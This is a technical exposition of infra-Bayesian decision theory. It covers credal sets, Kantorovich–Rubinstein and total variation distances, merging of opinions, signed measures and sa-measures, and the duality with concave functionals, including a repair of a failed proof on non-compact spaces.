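Convergence does follow if each update brings any two different credal sets closer together. Suppose a lit lamp stays lit with probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and a dark one lights with probability between 0.3 and 0.4. An interval [a, b] for the probability of light then becomes [0.3 + 0.5a, 0.4 + 0.5b] at the next step. If the lamp starts dark, the intervals are [0.3, 0.4], [0.45, 0.6], [0.525, 0.7] and so on. Each update halves the Hausdorff distance between any two intervals, so every starting interval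 converges to the only fixed one, [0.6, 0.8].

These examples involve forecasting the lamp without observing it. Caprio and colleagues caution that a rule for conditioning on evidence may not map credal sets to credal sets, or may not do so continuously, so one has to check both properties for each rule.

### Worst cases and limits of hypotheses

For a continuous utility function f, the expectation μ(f) is a continuous function of μ, so some member of any compact credal set attains the worst case. Without compactness, there may be no worst member. Suppose the credal set contains every distribution on the counter's histories, and the utility is 1/(k+1), where k is the first number shown. The expected utility is positive under every distribution but can be arbitrarily close to 0. The agent can still apply the maximin rule, which compares policies by the infimum of expected utility, whether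 or not any member attains it.

Compactness has a larger effect on whether a hypothesis is consistent. Suppose an agent specifies a hypothesis by infinitely many constraints, each setting a minimum for the expectation of some continuous function. If X is compact and each finite subset of the constraints has a distribution that satisfies it, then some distribution satisfies them all. Otherwise the sets of distributions that violate the individual constraints would form an open cover of ΔX, and finitely many of these sets would cover it, so no distribution would satisfy the corresponding finite subset of constraints. This result fails for the counter, where any finite number of the constraints "the first number is certain to exceed k", for k = 1, 2, 3, …, can be satisfied together, but no distribution satisfies them all.

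Any sequence of credal sets on a compact space has a subsequence that converges to a credal set, so limits of hypotheses are also hypotheses. The worst-case expectation of each continuous utility function converges along the same subsequence. A small error in specifying a credal set therefore changes the worst-case value of a given policy only slightly.

The same compactness results apply to distributions over policies. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) use a compact space of mixtures of deterministic policies to prove a minimax theorem for games with finitely many actions.

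Requiring hypotheses to be closed limits what they can express. For example, the hypothesis that the lamp almost surely lights only finitely often is not closed. Any belief μ is the weak limit, as n grows, of beliefs that follow μ for n steps and keep the lamp dark afterwards, and all of these satisfy the hypothesis. Its closure is therefore the set of all beliefs, which imposes no restriction. If an agent's utility function is continuous, replacing a hypothesis with its closure does not change the worst-case expected utility. But if the agent gets utility 1 when the lamp lights only finitely often and 0 otherwise, replacing this hypothesis with its closure lowers the worst-case expected utility from 1 to 0.

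## Distances between beliefs: Kantorovich–Rubinstein and total variation

Weak convergence concerns sequences of beliefs, but an error bound for an agent requires a distance between two beliefs. The *total variation distance* TV(μ, ν) is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν assign to the same event. The *Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance*, also known as Wasserstein-1, also uses the metric on histories, so beliefs that differ only about the distant future are close.

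### Transport cost and duality

A *coupling* of μ and ν is a joint distribution of two histories h and h′ in which h has distribution μ and h′ has distribution ν. KR(μ, ν) is the smallest expected distance between h and h′ over all couplings. If we picture μ as a pile of sand, a coupling is a plan for rearranging the pile into ν, and the expected distance is the average distance the sand moves.

Suppose that the agent at the lever box always pulls L. Under μ, the lamp lights with probability 0.5 at every step. Under ν, it does so for the first ten steps and then breaks. One transport plan pairs each history from μ with the history obtained by turning off every light after the first ten steps. For j ≥ 0, the first light turned off is at step 10 + j with probability 1/2^(j+1), and the paired histories are then 0.9^(10+j) apart. The expected distance is 0.9^10 × 0.5/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.32.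 No plan gives a smaller value, so this is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. The total variation distance is 1, because the lamp lights infinitely often with probability 1 under μ and 0 under ν.

Total variation distance is also an optimal transport cost, for the metric in which any two distinct histories are at distance 1. Gibbs and Su's *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* gives it as the lowest probability, over all couplings, that h and h′ differ. In the metric γ^t no two histories are more than 1 apart, so KR(μ, ν) ≤ TV(μ, ν). In other spaces, the upper bound is TV(μ, ν) times the largest distance between two points. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses this bound to convert total variation bounds on players' beliefs into KR bounds.

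The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem expresses the same distance in terms of expectations:

KR(μ, ν) = max { μ(f) − ν(f) : f has Lipschitz constant 1 }.

Half of this is easy to prove, since under any coupling μ(f) − ν(f) is the expectation of f(h) − f(h′), which is at most the expected distance between h and h′. The harder half is that the largest difference μ(f) − ν(f) equals the smallest expected distance. The KR distance is therefore the largest possible difference between two beliefs' expected values for a utility function with Lipschitz constant 1. The discounted utility U is one such function. In the example, its expected value is 0.5 under μ and about 0.33 under ν, a difference of about 0.17. Total variation distance has the same form, but f ranges over all measurable functions with values between 0 and 1, including those that depend only on the infinitely distant future.

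### The formula for histories

For most spaces, the optimization problem of finding the best plan has no explicit solution. It has one for histories because they form a tree. The vertices are the finite histories, and an edge joins each vertex to each of its one-step continuations. An edge from a history of length n − 1 to one of length n is assigned the length (γ^(n−1) − γ^n)/2. If h and h′ first differ at step t, the route from h up to their last common vertex and down to h′ has length γ^t, which is the distance between them.

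Any plan must carry at least |μ(C(w)) − ν(C(w))| of mass across the edge above w, because that is the surplus or deficit below it. *A geometric study of Wasserstein spaces* (Kloeckner, 2013) shows that an optimal plan carries no more than this across any edge. The KR distance is therefore the sum over all edges of the edge's length times this difference. *Wasserstein distance and metric trees* (Mathey-Prevot and Valette, 2021) proves the corresponding formula for distributions on the vertices of a tree. Its algorithm first moves surplus mass up toward the root, then down into the branches with a deficit.

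Let TVₙ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the first n steps. The differences |μ(C(w)) − ν(C(w))| over all w of length n sum to 2·TVₙ, so

KR(μ, ν) = (1 − γ) · (TV₁ + γ·TV₂ + γ²·TV₃ + …).

The weights sum to 1, so the KR distance is the average of TVₙ over the random number n of steps seen by an observer who stops watching after each step with probability 1 − γ. The utility function whose expected values under μ and ν differ most is a discounted sum that adds (1 − γ)γ^(n−1) for every n at which the first n steps of the history are more likely under μ than under ν.

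By the formula, the KR distance tends to zero exactly when every TVₙ does, which for finite A and O means that the probability of every finite history converges. Convergence in KR distance is therefore the same as weak convergence, as it is on every compact metric space. For signed measures, convergence in the corresponding norm need not be the same as weak convergence. For two fixed beliefs, the KR distance rises to the total variation distance as γ tends to 1, because the weight shifts to ever larger n.

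Since TVₙ never decreases with n, the formula also gives TVₙ ≤ KR(μ, ν)/γ^(n−1). For example, if KR(μ, ν) = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the two beliefs' probabilities differ by less than 0.003 for any event determined by the first 10 steps, and by less than 0.1 for any event determined by the first 44. From 67 steps onward, the bound exceeds 1 and is trivial.

### Two coins and two policies

Suppose the agent always pulls L, and L lights the lamp independently at each step with probability 0.50 under μ and 0.51 under ν. By the strong law of large numbers, the long-run frequency of light is 0.50 with probability 1 under μ and 0.51 with probability 1 under ν, so the total variation distance between μ and ν is 1.

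To bound the KR distance, draw a random number between 0 and 1 at each step. Light the lamp in h if the number is below 0.50, and in h′ if it is below 0.51. The two histories agree at each step with probability 0.99, so TVₙ is at most 1 − 0.99^n. For γ = 0.9, the formula then gives

KR(μ, ν) ≤ 1 − 0.1 × 0.99/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092.

The actual distance is only about 0.023, because TVₙ grows roughly with the square root of n. TVₙ is 0.01 for one step and about 0.05 for 44 steps, and it passes one half only after about 4,500 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives those later steps almost no weight. For γ = 0.9999, the distance between the same two beliefs is about 0.58.

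In the second example, two deterministic policies agree for the first 1,000 steps and always choose different actions afterwards. In any environment, TVₙ is 0 for n ≤ 1,000 and 1 for n > 1,000. The total variation distance is 1 and the KR distance is γ^1000, or about 10^(−46) for γ = 0.9. Both distances would be the same if the policies chose different actions only at step 1,000, because the history records the agent's actions.

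### Continuity of the map from policies to beliefs

In a fixed environment μ, the map from a policy π to the belief μ^π is discontinuous in total variation distance. Let πₙ pull L for n steps and R from then on. These policies converge to "always L", but each of their beliefs is at total variation distance 1 from the belief for "always L". The map is continuous in KR distance, because μ^π varies continuously in the weak topology. If two deterministic policies agree on all histories shorter than n, their beliefs are at most γ^n apart in KR distance, whatever the environment.

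Infra-Bayesianism needs this uniform bound because each hypothesis assigns a credal set to each policy. If a set of environments generates the hypothesis, then replacing π by a policy that agrees with π for n steps moves μ^π by at most γ^n for every environment μ in the set, and so moves the credal set by at most γ^n in Hausdorff distance.

Gelb states this continuity result in her exposition of credal sets, but the main text and the proof use different metrics. The main text uses the Hausdorff distance based on total variation, and the result is false for that metric, because a hypothesis with a single environment produces one-member credal sets, which the policies πₙ keep at distance 1. The main text also computes total variation by summing over individual points, which is correct for finite sets but would give 0 for the two coins. Her proof uses KR distance. It groups histories that agree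 up to a time T. Two policies that agree up to T give each group the same probability, and a function with Lipschitz constant 1 varies by at most γ^T within a group. This argument is sound, so the result holds if the main text uses KR distance instead of total variation.

If O is infinite, the credal sets can fail to converge even when the policies do. Suppose a counter replaces the lamp, and policy k again pulls R only at step 1, and only if the counter first showed k. These policies converge to "always L" in the product topology. But if the hypothesis contains, for each k, an environment in which the counter first shows k, then for every k the credal set of policy k contains a distribution under which the agent pulls R at step 1 with probability 1. The KR distance from this distribution to every member of the credal set of "always L" is at least γ, so the credal sets do not converge.

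### Merging of opinions

Total variation distance is too strict for comparing policies, but some learners' forecasts do converge to the truth in total variation. Let P be the true distribution of histories under the agent's policy, and let Q be the agent's belief. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the forecasts of P and Q then *merge*, meaning that with P-probability 1, the total variation distance between P and Q conditional on the history so far tends to zero. A Bayesian whose prior gives the truth a positive weight w satisfies the condition, because Q(E) ≥ w·P(E) for every event E.

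Suppose again that R lights the lamp with probability 0.9 or 0.3, that the agent finds both equally likely and always pulls R, and that 0.9 is correct. After nine lit pulls and one dark one, the false hypothesis has a posterior weight of about 0.0004. This weight equals the total variation distance between the agent's forecast and the truth, because the long-run frequency of light separates the two hypotheses perfectly. So the agent's probability for any event, however far in the future, is within 0.0004 of the correct one.

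The proof of the theorem uses the ratio Mₜ of the probabilities that P and Q give to the history so far. Under Q, this ratio is a martingale that converges to g, the density of P with respect to Q. Conditional on the history so far, P has density g/Mₜ with respect to Q, so the total variation distance between the two forecasts is half the conditional expectation under Q of |g/Mₜ − 1|. This distance becomes small as Mₜ converges to g. Dividing by Mₜ is safe because g is positive with P-probability 1.

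The theorem's conclusion holds with probability 1 under P. If P is a second agent's belief rather than the truth, the theorem guarantees only that this agent expects agreement, as *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) explains. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* adds that both agents expect agreement if each belief is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

Agreement does not imply that either agent is right about the distant future. Suppose two agents know that the lamp lights with some constant probability p. One has a uniform prior over p, and the other has the prior density 2p. After 90 lit steps and 10 dark ones, their forecasts are only about 0.014 apart in total variation. If p is 0.9, each forecast stays at distance 1 from the truth, because the frequency of light is then certain to tend to 0.9, and both agents give that event probability zero.

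No other prior would solve this problem for every p. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, so a belief that merged with every coin would have to give positive probability to each possible long-run frequency. This is impossible because the frequencies define uncountably many disjoint events, and only countably many disjoint events can have positive probability.

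### Weak merging and the far future

The agent with the uniform prior still learns a lot, since its probability for light at the next step converges to p. *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) extends Blackwell and Dubins's work to weaker senses of merging, motivated in part by convergence to equilibrium in infinite games. *Weak merging* requires only that, for each fixed k, the total variation distance between the forecasts for the next k steps tends to zero. This holds if the ratio of Q's probability for each new observation to P's tends to 1 with P-probability 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that the uniform prior meets this criterion for every coin.

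By the formula for histories, two forecasts merge weakly exactly when the KR distance between them converges to zero, provided steps are counted from the present. If steps are counted from step 0, any two beliefs conditional on the same first t steps are within γ^t of each other, even if neither agent has learned anything.

To see how the two kinds of merging differ, suppose that the lamp in fact always lights. One agent has the uniform prior over p. Another gives a prior probability of 1% to the hypothesis that the lamp always lights, and spreads the other 99% uniformly over p. After 999 lit steps, they assign these probabilities:

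| Event | Uniform prior | Prior with 1% on "always lights" |
|---|---|---|
| Lit at the next step | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| Lit at each of the next 1,000 steps | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lit forever | 0 | 0.91 |

With more evidence, the uniform prior's probability for "lit for the next 1,000 steps" also tends to 1, but its probability for "lit forever" remains zero, while the second agent's tends to 1. Leike makes the same point about "all ravens are black", which a learner comes to believe if it is true and the learner's belief merges with the truth in total variation.

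*Compatible Measures and Merging* (Lehrer and Smorodinsky, 1996) studies a still weaker notion of merging, under which forecasts may be wrong at a vanishing fraction of steps. For example, an agent might predict light correctly at most steps but give darkness a probability of one half at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that its errors never stop but become rare. According to Leike, Solomonoff's universal prior, on which AIXI is based, merges in total variation with every computable distribution, but it merges only in this weakest sense with the distribution of a coin whose bias is uncomputable.

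Weak merging is often enough for good decisions. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) notes that a sufficiently patient agent plays nearly optimally if its belief weakly merges with the truth. For an agent with discounted utility, where discounting restarts at each step, the KR distance between two beliefs under a given policy bounds the difference in that policy's expected value. Merging under one policy does not imply merging under another. In the "sturdy" and "fragile" environments, where the first pull of R may break the lamp, the beliefs under "always L" coincide, but those under "always R" are 0.99 apart in KR distance for γ = 0.9.

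The KR distance also allows for hypotheses that are only approximately true. Suppose an agent considers 101 coins, with biases 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Any other coin has a bias within 0.005 of one of these, so for γ = 0.9 the KR distance between the two is at most 0.05. Its total variation distance from each of the 101 coins is 1. Diffractor prefers the weak topology for infra-Bayesianism because convergence in total variation would require one of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly right, whereas weak convergence only requires accuracy over longer and longer stretches of time.

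## Signed measures and the structure of infradistributions

The difference ν − μ between two beliefs is a signed measure. It is countably additive, but negative for events that are less likely under ν than under μ. Suppose again that R lights the lamp with probability 0.9 or 0.3, and that the agent considers both equally likely. If the agent pulls R and the lamp lights, the agent's probability that the next pull of R will light the lamp rises from 0.6 to 0.75. The new belief minus the old one is therefore 0.15 for the event that the next pull lights the lamp and −0.15 for the event that it doesn't.

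If a bookmaker still sells bets at the old probabilities, 0.15 is the expected profit on a bet that pays 1 for light. Mackenzie (2025), in *Subjective inference*, considers an analyst who sees only an agent's ranking of events by how strongly a private clue supports them. A clue can count against an event, as when a shoeprint incriminates the butler and exonerates the maid, so some events can rank below the impossible event. Mackenzie proves that if such a ranking satisfies the standard axioms for comparing probabilities, except the one that requires an event to rank at least as high as its parts, then exactly one normalized signed measure represents it.

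Negative mass in an infradistribution serves only to make the mathematics of sets of beliefs work. The agent never assigns a negative probability to anything.

### The Jordan decomposition and the total variation norm

Let m be a finite signed measure on X. The Hahn decomposition theorem splits X into measurable sets P and N such that m is nonnegative on every measurable subset of P and nonpositive on every measurable subset of N. Let m⁺(E) = m(E ∩ P) and m⁻(E) = −m(E ∩ N). Both are ordinary measures, and m = m⁺ − m⁻. This is the *Jordan decomposition*, the only way to write m as a difference of two measures concentrated on disjoint sets. (Diffractor counts m⁻ as negative, so some signs in the original formulas differ from those here.)

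The total variation norm of a signed measure m is ‖m‖ = m⁺(X) + m⁻(X), which is 0.3 in the example. For two beliefs μ and ν, ‖ν − μ‖ is twice their total variation distance. The finite signed measures form a Banach space under this norm. A Cauchy sequence's values converge uniformly over all events, so the limit is countably additive.

Like total variation distance, the norm is too strict for infra-Bayesianism. For example, distributions with densities never converge to a point mass in this norm, as *Local well-posedness for a novel nonlocal model for cell-cell adhesion* (2024) points out. Diffractor therefore uses the weak topology on signed measures. In this topology, the continuous linear functionals are exactly the maps m ↦ m(f) with f in C(X), so any hyperplane that separates two sets of measures corresponds to a continuous utility function.

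### Why negative mass is useful

An infra-Bayesian agent's belief consists of pairs (m, b). An *a-measure* is a pair in which m is an ordinary measure and b ≥ 0. It assigns the value m(f) + b to a continuous utility function f with values between 0 and 1. The total mass of m need not be 1. The term b represents utility from branches that an observation has ruled out.

Separation theorems are the main tool for comparing sets of such pairs, and they require a vector space. The a-measures do not form one, because subtracting one from another can leave negative mass. Allowing m to be any finite signed measure and b any real number gives a vector space.

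Negative mass also helps to identify pairs that don't affect a worst case. Suppose the only outcomes are dark and lit, and let δ_lit be the point mass on lit. The a-measure (δ_lit, 0) gives f the value f(lit), while (0, 1) gives every f the value 1. Since f(lit) is at most 1, adding (0, 1) to a set that contains (δ_lit, 0) never changes the set's worst case. Subtracting (δ_lit, 0) from (0, 1) gives (−δ_lit, 1), which has negative mass and so is not an a-measure.

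An *sa-measure* is a pair (m, b) with b ≥ m⁻(X). These are exactly the pairs that give every f a nonnegative value, because m(f) is smallest when f is close to 1 on N and close to 0 on P. Continuous functions can approximate the indicator function of N as closely as we like, so the infimum of m(f) is −m⁻(X). Adding an sa-measure to a pair therefore never lowers the value of any utility function.

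Negative mass is allowed only because of the choice to measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives it an upper limit. If f could take arbitrarily large values, any negative mass would make a pair's value negative for some f, so only a-measures would qualify. Diffractor recalls that the theory's two developers, Diffractor and Kosoy, changed their minds about three times over which kind of pair to add.

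### From a set of pairs to an infradistribution

Let B be a nonempty set of sa-measures. Its expectation is the worst case

E_B(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in B }.

For a two-point example, let B contain M₁ = (δ_lit, 0) and M₂ = (½δ_dark, ½). Under M₁, the lamp is certain to light. M₂ puts probability ½ on darkness and ½ on a branch that an observation has already ruled out, where the agent would have received utility 1. The expectation is E_B(f) = min{ f(lit), ½ + ½f(dark) }.

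| f(dark) | f(lit) | Value under M₁ | Value under M₂ | E_B(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Different sets can have the same expectations, and a maximin agent would behave identically with any of them. Diffractor therefore enlarges each set as far as possible without changing its expectations.

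**Closure and convexity.** The value m(f) + b depends continuously on (m, b), so adding limits of members does not change the infimum. Adding mixtures does not change it either, because the value of a mixture lies between the values of its components. In the example, taking mixtures adds the segment between M₁ and M₂, whose midpoint is (½δ_lit + ¼δ_dark, ¼).

**Upper completion.** The next step is to add to B every sum of one of its members and an sa-measure. The resulting set is convex, and closed if X is compact. To prove that it is closed, suppose a sequence of such sums converges. The numbers b of the two summands are nonnegative and have a bounded sum, so both are bounded. Each b bounds the negative mass of its summand, and because the total mass of the sum converges, the positive masses are bounded too. Sa-measures with bounded b and bounded positive mass form a compact set, so both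 summands converge along some subsequence, and the limit is again such a sum.

No further pairs can be added without changing some expectation. Let B now be closed, convex and upper complete, and let M be a pair outside it. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous linear functional φ whose value at M is below its infimum over B. If φ were negative at some sa-measure, we could add ever larger multiples of that sa-measure to a member of B, and the infimum would be −∞. So φ is nonnegative on all sa-measures.

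Every nonzero functional φ of this kind is a positive multiple of (m, b) ↦ m(f) + b, where f(x) = φ(δₓ, 0)/φ(0, 1) is continuous and takes values between 0 and 1. It is at least 0 because (δₓ, 0) is an sa-measure, and at most 1 because (−δₓ, 1) is one too. Hence M gives some utility function a value below the worst case in B. In the two-point example, (½δ_dark, 0.4) is not in the upper completion, because it gives the utility function that is 1 at light and 0 at dark a value of 0.4, while the worst case is 0.5.

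A member of B is *minimal* if it is not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure. In the example, the minimal points form the segment from M₁ to M₂. Every member of a closed set B is a minimal point plus an sa-measure, so the minimal points alone determine all expectations.

Diffractor proves this with Zorn's lemma, but there is a simpler argument. An sa-measure (m, b) gives the constant utility ½ the value

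½m(X) + b = ½‖m‖ + (b − m⁻(X)),

which is positive unless both m and b are zero. Given a member M of B, consider the members from which one can reach M by adding an sa-measure. They form a compact set, so one of them gives the constant ½ the smallest value. That member is minimal, because removing a nonzero sa-measure from it would lower this value further.

In an infradistribution, every minimal point must be an a-measure. Without this condition, raising the utility of an outcome could lower the agent's overall valuation. For instance, the sa-measure (δ_lit − ½δ_dark, ½) gives a utility function f the value f(lit) + ½ − ½f(dark), which falls as f(dark) rises.

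Diffractor also requires E_B(f) to be uniformly continuous in f. An infradistribution is called *bounded* if the masses of its minimal points have a common upper bound, which is a stronger condition than uniform continuity.

**Normalization.** An infradistribution must also satisfy E_B(0) = 0 and E_B(1) = 1. If a set meets all the other conditions, subtracting E_B(0) from every b and then dividing both m and b by E_B(1) − E_B(0) normalizes it. For example, the upper completion of (0.4δ_lit, 0.2) has expectations 0.2 at 0 and 0.6 at 1, so normalization turns (0.4δ_lit, 0.2) into (δ_lit, 0). Normalization applies the same increasing linear transformation to every expectation, so the agent's preferences stay the same.

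Normalization fails if E_B(0) = E_B(1). In that case, the only minimal point is (0, b) for some b, so every utility function has the same worst-case value and no choice matters. For a single distribution, the corresponding problem is conditioning on an event of probability zero.

### Duality with concave functionals

One can also describe an infradistribution by its expectations alone. Let X be a compact metric space, and let C(X, [0,1]) be the set of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. The map that sends an infradistribution H to h(f) = E_H(f) is a one-to-one correspondence between infradistributions on X and functions h from C(X, [0,1]) to [0,1] that are

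- concave: h(pf + (1−p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(g) for 0 ≤ p ≤ 1,
- monotone: h(f) ≤ h(g) whenever f ≤ g,
- uniformly continuous, and
- normalized: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

The inverse map sends h to the set of all pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f, or equivalently

b ≥ sup { h(f) − m(f) : f in C(X, [0,1]) }.

In the two-point example with m = ½δ_dark, the supremum is ½, attained when f(lit) = 1, and this recovers M₂. The supremum is a form of the Legendre–Fenchel transform from convex analysis, so Diffractor calls the correspondence LF-duality. Probability distributions correspond to the linear functionals h. This form of the duality can fail on noncompact spaces.

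Each pair (m, b) in H defines an affine function f ↦ m(f) + b, and h is the infimum of these functions, so h is concave. It is also monotone, because the infimum depends only on the minimal points of H, which are a-measures. The earlier separation argument shows that H contains every pair whose affine function lies on or above h, so h determines H.

To go from functionals to sets, start with h and let H consist of all pairs whose affine functions lie on or above it. Each f imposes one linear inequality on (m, b), so H is closed and convex. It is upper complete because adding an sa-measure never lowers a value. The harder step is to prove that H has expectation h:

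1. Fix a function f₀ and a number ε > 0. Consider all points (f, t) with t ≤ h(f), which form the region on or below the graph of h. This region is closed and convex, and it does not contain the point (f₀, h(f₀) + ε).
2. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, some hyperplane separates the point from the region. The hyperplane cannot be vertical, because the region contains (f₀, h(f₀)), directly below the point.
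3. The hyperplane is therefore the graph of a continuous affine function that lies above h everywhere and below h(f₀) + ε at f₀.
4. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, this affine function has the form m(f) + b for some signed measure m, so the pair (m, b) belongs to H. Since ε was arbitrary, E_H(f₀) = h(f₀).

The signed measure in the fourth step may have negative mass, but monotonicity lets us remove it. We replace (m, b) by the a-measure (m⁺, b − m⁻(X)). The value of f under the new pair equals the value under (m, b) of the function that is f on P and 1 on N. That function is at least f, so by monotonicity its value under (m, b) is at least h(f). The function may be discontinuous, but continuous functions approximate it. The new pair therefore belongs to H. The old pair is the sum of the new one and the sa-measure (−m⁻, m⁻(X)), so every minimal point is an a-measure.

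Bounded infradistributions correspond to Lipschitz functionals h. The infradistribution h(f) = √μ(f), where μ is a probability distribution, is not bounded. Its minimal points are the pairs (λμ, 1/(4λ)) with λ ≥ ½, so their masses have no upper bound. The functionals min{ √μ(f), k·μ(f) }, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, are Lipschitz and come within 1/(4k) of h for every f. So limits of bounded infradistributions can be unbounded, which is why Diffractor requires only uniform continuity. Under this weaker condition, the space of infradistributions is complete, with the distance between two infradistributions defined as the largest difference between their expectations.

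Diffractor expects convex analysis to already contain the basic results about these sets, and regards the extra number b, which makes consistent updating possible, as one of the main innovations. *Representation of increasing convex functionals* (2015) gives a close classical counterpart. Under suitable conditions, an increasing convex functional on bounded measurable functions is a maximum, over nonnegative measures, of the integral minus a penalty. Reversing signs turns the maximum into a minimum and the penalty into b. The measures in this result are only finitely additive. For continuous functions on a compact space, the Riesz–Markov theorem guarantees that the measures are countably additive.

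### The withdrawn Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric

Diffractor originally used the KR metric on the space of signed measures, but later removed that definition and adopted weak convergence instead. The KR norm of a signed measure m is

‖m‖_KR = sup { m(f) : f has Lipschitz constant 1 and |f| ≤ 1 }.

Without the condition |f| ≤ 1, large constant functions would make the supremum infinite whenever m(X) ≠ 0. For two beliefs μ and ν about histories, ‖μ − ν‖_KR is the KR distance defined earlier.

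Convergence in this norm does not imply weak convergence. Let xₙ be histories with d(xₙ, x) = γ^n, and let

mₙ = γ^(−n/2) · (δ_{xₙ} − δₓ).

A function with Lipschitz constant 1 differs by at most γ^n between xₙ and x, so ‖mₙ‖_KR = γ^(−n/2) · γ^n = γ^(n/2), which tends to 0. The function f(h) = √d(h, x) is continuous and takes values between 0 and 1, so it is a legitimate utility function. But mₙ(f) = γ^(−n/2) · γ^(n/2) = 1 for every n.

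In the lever box with γ = 0.9, let x be "always L, always dark", and let xₙ differ from it only in that the lamp lights at step n. For n = 44, the measure mₙ puts a mass of about 10.2 on xₙ and −10.2 on x. Its KR norm is only about 0.1, but the integral of f against it is still 1. This is possible because the square-root function f is continuous but not Lipschitz, as its slope is unbounded near x. *Atomic decomposition of finite signed measures on compacts of R^n* (2020) cites the general result that the dual of the signed measures under the KR norm consists of the Lipschitz functions rather than all continuous ones.

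The KR norm also makes the space incomplete. *Homogenisation of dynamical optimal transport on periodic graphs* (2021) derives this from the open mapping theorem for every compact metric space that contains an infinite convergent sequence. The partial sums m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ are an explicit example. They form a Cauchy sequence because the norms γ^(n/2) have a finite sum, but a limit would have mass γ^(−n/2) at xₙ for every n, and these masses add up to infinity.

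Weak convergence of nets, as opposed to sequences, does not imply convergence in the KR norm either. A weak neighborhood of 0 restricts the integrals of only finitely many continuous functions. For any k functions and k + 1 distinct points, some nonzero linear combination of the point masses at those points integrates all k functions to 0. Every multiple of this combination lies in the neighborhood, however large its KR norm. *Kantorovich type topologies on spaces of measures and convergence of barycenters* (Afonin and Bogachev, 2022) uses the existence of such combinations for a related example. In fact, when X is infinite, no metric gives the weak topology on the whole space of signed measures.

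Afonin and Bogachev prove that the KR norm does give the weak topology on two smaller classes of sets: sets of nonnegative measures, which include all probability distributions, and tight sets of signed measures with bounded total variation norm. If X is compact, every set of measures is tight, so a bound on this norm is enough. *Monge-Kantorovich norms on spaces of vector measures* (2014) adds that each set {m : ‖m‖ ≤ a} is then a compact metric space under the KR norm.

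The proof for compact X shows why the bound matters. By the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, every function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and |f| ≤ 1 is within ε of one of finitely many such functions. If a sequence of measures converges weakly, its integrals against these finitely many functions converge, and the error for all the others is at most ε times the sum of the norms of the measures involved. Conversely, Lipschitz functions approximate every continuous function, with an error in the integrals that is again proportional to those norms. In the counterexample, ‖mₙ‖ = 2γ^(−n/2) grows without bound, so an arbitrarily small difference between two functions can produce a large difference between their integrals.

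Withdrawing the KR metric does not change which sets are infradistributions, so an agent's possible beliefs remain the same. Near any sa-measure, in either topology, b and the total mass m(X) are bounded. Since m⁻(X) ≤ b, the negative mass is bounded too, and so is the positive mass, which equals m(X) + m⁻(X). The two topologies therefore agree on the set of sa-measures, and the same sets of sa-measures are closed in both. In the counterexample, each mₙ forms an sa-measure only when paired with some b ≥ γ^(−n/2), and these b diverge. The correction is still necessary for statements about the whole vector space, such as the claim that m(f) + b is continuous in (m, b) for every continuous f.

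## Infradistributions on non-compact spaces: a failed proof and its repair

The proof of the duality between infradistributions and concave functionals used the Riesz–Markov theorem, which requires a compact space. An agent that reads a counter or an unbounded meter has a noncompact space of histories. An observation can also reduce a compact space to a noncompact one. For example, if readings range from 0 to 1 and an observation rules out only 0, the remaining readings form a noncompact Polish space.

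Diffractor therefore extended the theory to every Polish space X. A utility function f can now be any bounded continuous function from X to the real numbers, written f ∈ C_b(X), instead of only one with values between 0 and 1. Because these functions have no common bound, only pairs with m = 0 and b ≥ 0 give every f a nonnegative value. Upper completion therefore only increases b and never introduces negative mass. A pair is minimal if lowering its b would take it out of the set.

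*LBIT Proofs 1* gave the first proof of the extended duality in December 2020. The proof assumes that the functional h is concave, monotone, normalized and Lipschitz, and that compact sets nearly determine its values. But the paper wrongly claims that the step recovering h from its set of a-measures needs only continuity and concavity.

### A functional that no set of a-measures represents

Let X be the set of natural numbers, where the agent cares only about the first number the counter shows. Every function on X is continuous. Let

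h(f) = lim inf f(n),

the smallest value that f keeps returning to, at least approximately, as n grows. If f alternates between 0.2 and 0.7 from some point on, then h(f) = 0.2, whatever came before.

This functional is monotone, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. It is 1-Lipschitz, because changing every value of f by at most ε changes h(f) by at most ε. It is concave, because the lim inf of a sum is at least the sum of the lim infs.

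Now let fₙ be 0 for the numbers up to n and 1 afterwards. Then h(fₙ) = 1 for every n. If a set of a-measures represented h, some member (m, b) would give the constant function 0 a value b < ½. Since m(fₙ) + b ≥ h(fₙ) = 1, the measure m would give the numbers above n a mass of more than ½ for every n. But no number lies above every n, so by countable additivity these masses must tend to zero as n grows.

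No a-measure lies above h. For any c > 0, h(c·fₙ) = c, so m(fₙ) ≥ 1 − b/c. Since c can be arbitrarily large, m would have to give the numbers above n a mass of at least 1 for every n. The formula that should turn h into a set of a-measures therefore produces the empty set, whose worst case is +∞ for every utility function.

### Finitely additive probabilities

The proof failed because it treated the finite signed measures as the dual of C_b(X). This is correct for compact X, but for non-compact X the dual is larger. The Hahn–Banach theorem still provides a hyperplane above the graph of h, but the hyperplane's slope may not be a measure.

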